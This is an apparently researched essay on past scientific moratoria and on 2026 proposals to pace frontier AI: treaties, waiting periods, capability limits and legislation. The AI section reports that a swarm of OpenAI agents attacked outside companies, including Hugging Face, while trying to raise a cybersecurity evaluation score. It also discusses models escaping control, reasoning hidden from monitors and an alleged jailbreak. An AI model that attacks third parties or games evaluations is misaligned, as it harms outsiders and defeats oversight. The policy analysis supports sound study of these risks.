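In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and voted to resume most of the paused research on recombinant DNA under strict precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set a level of physical containment for each type of experiment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and a shower on leaving (P4). They also set a level of biological containment, which at the higher levels meant using bacteria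 too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive.

Congress never made the guidelines law. The National Library of Medicine says that no state or local proposal succeeded either, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months from July 1976 and then passed its own ordinance. Elsewhere, the main sanction was the loss of NIH money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to treat two patients in Israel and Italy for an inherited blood disease. NIH's penalties affected his existing grants and, for three years, his chances of winning new ones. The guidelines did not cover companies, though some submitted their plans voluntarily.

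LeRoy Walters served on the NIH committee that oversaw recombinant DNA research. In his foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, Walters estimates that the moratorium and the guidelines that followed set research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the lack of a clear procedure for revising the guidelines did more damage than their initial strictness. By 1979 Maxine Singer, an Asilomar organiser, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly. NIH had lifted most of the restrictions by about 1982.

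Some projects suffered more than average. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a military P4 laboratory in England, where the experiment failed because of contamination with rat DNA. A rival team working with the start-up Genentech succeeded first by making the gene chemically, a method subject to looser rules.

Fredrickson noticed that the restrictions also hampered the experiments that could have shown how dangerous the work was. The same difficulty arises in Gans's model, where nobody can learn about a technology until someone uses it. NIH found a partial way around it. In a P4 laboratory, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious in that form than on its own, and the results, published in 1979, helped to justify relaxing the guidelines.

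No accident confirmed the original fears, so no one can identify a harm that the moratorium prevented. Walters still thinks the caution was reasonable, because scientists in 1974 had no firm basis for estimating the danger. That seems right about the pause itself, which was short and covered few experiments. The same reasoning is a weaker defence of the 1978 guidelines, because the evidence was better by then and the restrictions had barely changed.

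### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it. Work that gives a pathogen a new ability of this kind is called *gain-of-function* research.

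In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in their work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended the pause to a year, and no signatory is known to have broken it. But journals published Fouchier's and Kawaoka's original two studies during the pause, so other laboratories could read the methods.

The US government imposed a second pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents in its own laboratories, one of which may have exposed about 75 staff to live anthrax. The government stopped new funding for research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause first affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. Some tried to adapt MERS to mice, which cannot normally catch it, so that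 researchers could test treatments.

The most serious dispute about compliance was over a definition. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit organisation, had an NIH grant for work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH agreed that these experiments were outside the pause, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a virus grew much faster than expected. One of the combined viruses later made mice sicker than the original had, and NIH said that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The government barred the organisation from federal funding for five years in January 2025. (The viruses in those experiments were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.)

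In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review by a panel at the health department. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Reason (2025) criticizes both these rules and the next version for letting funding agencies such as NIH decide which experiments needed the tougher scrutiny, since the agencies might want to support that research.

That next version never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. An executive order signed the day before gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, and called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The replacement took 441 days, so researchers spent more than a year under a suspension without knowing what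 the permanent rules would be.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven prohibited outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade a vaccine or changing which species it can infect. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims to produce one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could also have serious consequences for society. When such an outcome is only possible, a single national board must review the project first, normally within 90 days. A researcher whose experiment may have breached these limits must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years.

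Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the policy's main change as a move from covering a limited list of pathogens to judging research by its consequences. A list is easier to apply but misses anything its writers left out. Judging consequences avoids this gap but requires researchers to predict the result of an experiment they haven't done. Each year, the board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work would not have dangerous consequences.

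The new policy deals only partly with the conflict of interest. Board members must have no conflicts, but the funding agencies set up the board and make the final decisions on grants. Oversight of privately funded research is a larger gap. An institution that receives federal life-science money has to report risky work that it funds in other ways, while one that receives none is "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar precautions. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take new legislation.

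Critics quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) say existing safeguards work and ask what gap another committee would fill. Supporters of the research believe it helps people recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Nobody has measured how much of that work the pauses prevented.

Estimates of the danger are even further apart. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated that each year of such flu research in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier replied that, given his laboratory's precautions, an escape that spread between people should happen less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is more than three million times lower than the bottom of their range. The difference comes mainly from disagreement about whether accident records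 at other laboratories apply to his. Ord and his colleagues' point about flawed arguments applies to a probability that small, so Fouchier's calculation can't establish the risk even if its arithmetic is right.

### Editing inherited genes

CRISPR made it practical to edit a human embryo, and any change made early enough would pass to that person's descendants. In March 2015 a group of scientists and ethicists, including Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. That October, UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a halt to such editing until after a wider public debate, UN News (2015) reported. This case differs from the other three because the committee was worried about eugenics as well as safety. Even experiments that answered the safety questions would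 not settle whether parents should choose their children's genes.

The 2015 *Science* article discouraged starting pregnancies with edited embryos but not research on them, and laboratories in China and Britain went on editing embryos that they did not intend to implant. A later survey found that about 75 countries have some form of ban on such pregnancies. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to start one.

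In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to copy a natural *CCR5* gene mutation that protects against HIV. The edits did not match it, and some of the girls' cells may lack them. The medical case was also weak, because clinics can already wash the sperm of a father with HIV to prevent him from passing on the virus. A third edited child was born in 2019.

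Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had raised his own money and used forged ethics documents. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, but none made them public. He had added the trial to a Chinese public register only in November 2018, and a journalist discovered it there shortly before the announcement. He might have kept the births secret for years if he had wanted to.

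In 2019 a group led by the geneticist Eric Lander proposed that countries forbid pregnancies with gene-edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide individually whether to allow them. Governments never agreed. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Within months, the American start-up Preventive had nevertheless raised about $30 million from investors to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and another, Manhattan Genomics, had announced similar plans. Preventive said it would not start a pregnancy until research had shown the method to be safe.

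A private company can pay for heritable genome editing without a government grant, and wealthy parents might travel to a country that permits it. He Jiankui also worked without the usual funders, but he had no legal market for his service. If a company found one, the restraint on this work would come under commercial pressure, which has so far been largely absent.

Patients have probably lost little so far from the restraint on editing embryos. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help the few who can't produce one, such as couples in which both partners have the same recessive disease. Doctors can also edit a patient's own cells without affecting any children, and regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment that does this, for sickle-cell disease, in 2023. This alternative reduces what patients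 lose from the restraint and makes it easier to maintain.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once. Scientists, however, might eventually build one.

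In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing organisms. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics work by fitting the shapes of molecules, so they might not stop a mirror bacterium. It could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread in the wild with little to check it. Many nutrients would have the wrong shape for it, but scientists think it could live on some that are identical to their mirror images.

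Some signatories of the warning had wanted to build mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped because of the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. That makes the warning more credible than one from people with no stake in the research, but it doesn't show that the danger is real, because much of the case extrapolates from how natural bacteria behave.

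This moratorium has interrupted very little work. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. They asked for the moratorium to last until compelling evidence shows that mirror life would be safe. No one is known to have defied it, but no one could have succeeded yet. WHO puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates ten to 30 years. It could come sooner. In 2026 researchers at Minnesota made a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals, nicknamed SpudCell, and reported that it could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. SpudCell is not made of mirror molecules, but some of the same assembly methods might help someone build a cell that is.

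Official bodies have responded to mirror life unusually early. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, recommended a global forum to define "red lines". The US funding ban of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror organisms. But The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that there is no binding global ban, and that many of the funding restrictions don't apply to private work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for laws.

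Scientists disagree about how far research on mirror-image biology should go. Individual mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. The drug etelcalcetide, which treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Very little would be lost by banning complete mirror organisms, since chemists could probably make enough of these molecules without them. Some scientists want research to stop earlier, before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins inside a cell. That would leave a wider margin of safety, but a mirror ribosome might be the best way to make large mirror proteins for medicine. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping the wider field.

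In the Straits Times article, scientists in Singapore propose increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, doubt that adjusting along the way would give much protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and it might already be too late by the first successful experiment. Officials could compromise by fixing in advance the stages at which scrutiny increases, for example by requiring approval before anyone combines a mirror ribosome with a mirror genome. This would work only for laboratories that reported what they were doing.

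Kalra and colleagues also want the United States to promise not to build mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. The promise makes sense because a second mirror bacterium would offer no defence against the first. They urge early cooperation with China for the same reason. In most arms races such a promise would be poor strategy, because a rival's weapon is a reason to build one's own. A government would be tempted to race to build mirror life only if it rejected the warning or thought it could control the organism as a weapon.

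### Whether these cases are typical

Matthijs Maas has listed about 160 technologies that people may have delayed or given up, and his essay for Verfassungsblog includes several of them. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material without an explosion.

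One objection is that people abandoned many of these technologies because they didn't work well or weren't profitable. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries seem a more likely cause. His list also includes Project Westford, an American plan to reflect radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit. The United States launched hundreds of millions of needles in 1963 and the system worked, but it gave up the idea largely because communications satellites were better. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but long-range missiles had also removed most of the need for them. If most of the 160 cases are like these, his list provides little evidence about whether people can give up something they badly want.

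Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish, and says that real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion seems to have been decisive in only a few cases. But he reasonably replies that the list probably misses some cases of restraint, because abandoned projects leave few records, and that after a country gives up a technology, people tend to assume it could never have worked. Restraint can also make a technology unprofitable. Concorde lost money partly because the United States and other countries banned supersonic flight over land.

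The biological cases avoid most of this objection because the techniques generally worked. Recombinant DNA became the basis of a large industry, the flu experiments had already succeeded, and He Jiankui's edited embryos became living children. Only mirror life might turn out to be impossible. But these cases are poor evidence that people will give up something profitable for long. Recombinant DNA was the only one of the four with a large payoff in sight, and scientists stopped only a small part of that research for seven months. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method during the pause.

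### What the lasting cases share

The four cases differ in ways that help explain how well the restraint held:

| | Who could do it | Power of funders | How others would learn of a breach | Commercial gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | A few dozen laboratories at first, then many | Strong in universities, weak in companies | Publications and colleagues | Large, but years away |
| **Dangerous pathogens** | A small number of specialised laboratories | Strong for public grants | Publications and grant reports | Small |
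| **Inherited gene editing** | Potentially many clinics | Weak, because parents or investors can pay | Perhaps only if someone talks | Possibly large |
| **Mirror life** | Nobody yet | Strong while the work needs large investments | Few reliable warning signs | Small for organisms, larger for molecules |

Restraint held best where few groups could do the work, a funder could punish violators, others were likely to find out, and nobody expected to make much money soon. He Jiankui committed the one clear breach of a call to stop, and most of these conditions were weak in his case. Human reproductive cloning also fits the pattern. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys in 2018, yet there is no verified case of a cloned person. Cloning people would have earned little money, and many countries banned it. Cline is a partial exception, since he went ahead even though he depended on NIH grants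 and the NIH could punish him.

Duration matters as much as any of these conditions. Suppose 30 laboratories could break a moratorium, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one breach is under 2 percent over seven months, but about 45 percent over 20 years. With only five laboratories, the 20-year chance would be about 10 percent. So the success of the 1974 pause is weak evidence that an open-ended one would last, and keeping the number of capable groups small greatly reduces the risk of a breach.

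These cases are too few to show which conditions are essential. If mirror life is excluded and the moratoria on recombinant DNA and pathogen research are counted as having held, two of three held, with genome editing the exception. Even if those three were a random sample, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the share of moratoria that hold would be 9 to 99 percent. They aren't random, because historians remember the famous ones, and they aren't independent, because scientists in 2015 deliberately followed the example of 1974. The conditions also tend to occur together, so these cases can't show whether strong funders would be enough without a small number of laboratories.

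The mechanisms in these cases are better evidence than the overall outcomes, because people can observe them directly. NIH changed what universities did by controlling their funding, but its rules failed to reach companies. The cases don't establish that a moratorium has ever prevented a catastrophe, since nobody knows what would have happened without one.

How reliably a moratorium must be followed also depends on how much harm one breach could do. As far as anyone knows, He Jiankui exposed three children to the risks of gene editing, and governments then strengthened their laws. A single breach involving mirror life might leave governments no chance to respond that way.

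## Restraint in the development of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Its development meets only one of the conditions that helped moratoria in biology last, which is that few organisations can do the work. The companies raise their own money, so no funder can punish one that breaks an agreement. Outsiders can't easily see what happens inside a data centre, and the expected profits are enormous.

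By the end of 2026, the heads of two leading American laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, were asking for limits on their own industry. Their proposals and the more drastic ones from outside the industry differ in what they would limit, who would decide, and how violations would be detected.

### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a public and verifiable six-month pause in training frontier AI systems that would include every key developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, started a rival AI company the same year.

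Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested milder restraints. Developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, and an international authority could inspect any project above a certain size. OpenAI did not give a figure for the yearly limit.

A developer supports Koh and Sanguanmoo's judgement that the 2023 call looks premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause "made little sense" then because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a fair point about experiments, but the letter also called for shared rules and outside audits. People could have started work on both without a more powerful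 model, and they were still arguing about both in late 2026.

Amodei says he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Their targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Nobody can check that forecast, but Anthropic had milder incidents of its own.

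Later that month, employees of OpenAI and other AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It claimed that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted the ability to slow down, which is less than the 2023 letter had demanded, and a government could agree to that without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

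### Limiting the size of training runs

The most drastic detailed proposal is a treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence until someone can make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think this might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone.

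Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit other powers. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the treaty's limit, so companies would be forbidden to train models with as much computation as some that anyone can already download. People could keep using existing models.

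To make breaches visible, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more computing power outside these centres than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs roughly 5 × 10^14 training operations a second in practice, so 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A single hidden cluster of the permitted size would therefore pose little threat.

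A hundred such clusters working together could reach the treaty's upper limit in two weeks, if their owners found a way to train one model over ordinary internet connections without losing speed. Better training methods could also get developers around the limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would fit under the limit in roughly seven months to two years.

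The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restriction. This is probably the treaty's weakest part, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily detect a good idea that a researcher has at home. Much of the work that makes AI more capable also makes it cheaper to run for harmless purposes.

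Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the system would create some openings for authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that an American pause without China might gain only about six months.

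The AI Futures Project has proposed less sweeping forms of pacing, including a five-year pause and the monthly risk ceiling that Gan tested. A risk ceiling limits the risk itself, which is what people care about. But nobody can measure that risk directly, so a developer and a regulator who disagreed about whether the ceiling had been crossed would have no simple way to settle the dispute.

### Limiting how fast AI improves AI

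In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to frontier AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He instead wants *pacing*, which he defined in September as giving companies time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without stopping technical progress.

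His September plan had three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he wanted an antitrust waiver for the second step. He suggested a limit on how fast AI could improve itself for the third, modelled on the 1970s treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles, though he thought this was barely possible.

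The November essay turned the plan into five principles for an American law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models. Evaluators would work inside each company. Developers would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. The law would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had asked for much less, proposing that each developer engage at least one independent evaluator to review its reports.

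The 60-to-90-day waiting period is the most novel of the five. A 90-day wait allows at most four handovers from one model to the next each year, and a 60-day wait allows six. If a company takes six months to develop each model, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to about nine months. If AI cut development to one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from one month to about four, so the rule would slow a company most when its research was accelerating most. These figures are upper limits on the slowdown, because the company could keep working with its older model during the wait.

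In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the 60- or 90-day wait before the next model to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is more like a reactor's delayed neutrons, which give the operator time to respond, because it delays the next model without changing it. It helps only if someone uses the time to look for problems and has the power to act on them.

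That job would fall mainly to the embedded evaluators. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Under his September commitment, the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers at Anthropic and could talk directly to employees. They could also publish their conclusions. Anthropic could remove sensitive details, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

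The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories have so far let evaluators in but withheld some access to protect their intellectual property. An earlier investigation at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how such protection can limit what the public learns. METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic then redacted the explanation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers to speed up.

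He may be right about that, and the headline figure would not have become public without METR. But readers have to take the reasoning on trust, and the figure is uncertain. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

### Limiting capability itself

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It wants to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI thinks even a perfectly aligned system, one that tries to do what people want, could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The proposed limit goes further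 than Amodei's principles, which in theory allow a model to become as capable as its developer likes if the safeguards keep up.

A capability limit needs a measure of capability. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI thinks the most promising basis is *perplexity*, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. If p is the probability a model gave to each word that came next, its perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

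Perplexity is an attractive measure because it tends to improve smoothly as models grow, while exam scores stop being informative once every model passes. OpenAI has also decided to publish its progress on perplexity. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors can sustain a slower pace only if they can see how fast the others are moving, so publishing this information might help.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be an unreliable legal limit. Training that rewards correct answers can make a model far better at mathematics, as it did with DeepSeek-R1, without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the limit could also train a finished model to predict ordinary text slightly worse while leaving its useful abilities intact. Perplexity can't show how far a model is ahead of people, because even fairly old models beat people at guessing the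 next word. It can be used to rank similar models, but someone would still have to decide which rank is too high.

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on *monitorability*, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Developers currently learn a lot from the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports a warning from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A rule based on monitorability would stop developers when they could no longer tell what they had built, which seems a better place to stop than any particular perplexity. But OpenAI accepts that interpreting such standards will take judgement, so it matters a great deal whether the people interpreting them work for the developer.

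### What governments can enforce

The US government had already shown that it could stop a company without any of these laws when it used export controls to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 to 30 June. The blogger thezvi says in *AI #173* that the alleged jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix faulty code. He argues that preventing this would make the model worse at programming, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune describes the delay as part of a policy with few rules and little transparency.

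So officials had the power to impose restraint, but they had no published test that a developer could try to meet. The order also did not address the danger that worries Amodei most, a model that speeds up research inside the company.

The European Commission has clearer powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order developers to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw models from the European market. From August 2026, it can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with sales of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. But the Commission's power over an American company comes from controlling access to the European market. A company that kept its most dangerous model in its American laboratory would have little to fear from being shut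 out of Europe.

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Because it is voluntary, it is private caution by the definition used here, despite the president's signature. That month the White House also agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel might stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it does not limit AI development.

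Members of Congress have several bills to choose from:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.
- **Anthropic's draft**, which leaked in the autumn, would allow a halt only for an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.
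- **A bill from Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders** would ban superintelligence permanently.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains that under Anthropic's draft only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only a federal judge in Washington could order one. No other official could suspend a model, which would prevent a repeat of the June order. The word "imminent" may matter more than the number of victims, because a judge might not consider a 1 percent chance of killing a million people imminent, even though the expected loss is 10,000 lives.

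The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In November, however, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his position after the criticism, or "most areas" may exclude those covered by the draft. The sponsors of three state laws had called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

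### The case against slowing down

Trump opposes most of this. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes posts in which he calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and says the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He has also argued that strict rules would help China catch up. This argument deserves more attention than his other claims, although the estimates of the American lead suggest there is room for a modest slowdown.

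Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that the way to develop a technology safely was in the open, where others could examine it. Nvidia sells chips for AI, so Huang would lose money from a slowdown. His argument still has some force against a system in which a few companies hold back their best models and publish redacted reports about them. It is weaker if an openly available model turns out to be dangerous, because nobody can recall the copies.

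Opponents could also cite the Hugging Face attack as a success for trial and error. The agents did little damage, outsiders investigated, and OpenAI tightened its security. Amodei replies that the damage was small only because the agents were weak. If he is right that abilities are growing quickly, each such failure will do more damage than the last, and eventually one may do more than people can recover from.

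Others suspect the motives of the companies asking for rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate claims and concluded that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued in 2026 that Amodei has too large a stake in the AI race for the public to take his advice at face value.

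The details of the proposals give mixed evidence of self-interest. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would burden Anthropic more than a start-up, which has no such model, so it is a poor way to keep newcomers out. Self-interest more easily explains the leaked draft, which would make it hard for the government to stop any large developer.

Other critics think pacing is too weak. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included China. The answer matters because, if it is no, the risk from authoritarian states isn't what decides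 Amodei's position.

### Whether governments can decide later

Barnett, one of the researchers behind the MIRI treaty, argues that if governments wait for better evidence of the danger, restraint may be impossible by the time the evidence arrives. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the option. He thinks four would be reversible, such as states refusing inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as chips spreading to places nobody is tracking. The other five would be almost impossible to undo, including the discovery of much more efficient training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

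Training a frontier model is easier to monitor than running one. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, while the finished model may run on a few. Barnett estimates that the largest openly available models are around a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so a country could never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. A government could have prevented the training by watching a few hundred buildings, but once the model exists, it would have to watch almost every small cluster of chips in the world to prevent its use.

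One can accept his argument without believing that AI is dangerous now. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments will one day want to restrain AI, and that being able to do so would then be worth 100 units. If they have an even chance of losing that ability without preparation, preparing is worth up to 5 units today (0.1 × 0.5 × 100). By that standard, keeping a register of large chip clusters might well be worthwhile, but banning large training runs might not be.

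Barnett adds that it may be impossible to recognise the point of no return in advance, and he recommends caution for that reason. But people could use a deadline that nobody can identify to justify almost any early measure. A sceptic can reasonably accept the measures that impose little burden and can be withdrawn, and ask for more evidence before accepting the rest.

Most of the rules adopted or promised so far would not preserve the option of halting AI training. Auditors and risk reports show what a company says about its models, but to halt training, governments would first need to know where the chips are. Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills, and the one on chip security comes closer because it would require a way to check the location of exported chips.

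### What the companies did on their own

Until a legislature acts, only the companies can restrain the training of frontier models, and their record in 2026 was mixed. In February Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge had applied regardless of what rivals did, so it would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage when a rival was close behind, and the company removed it before that happened.

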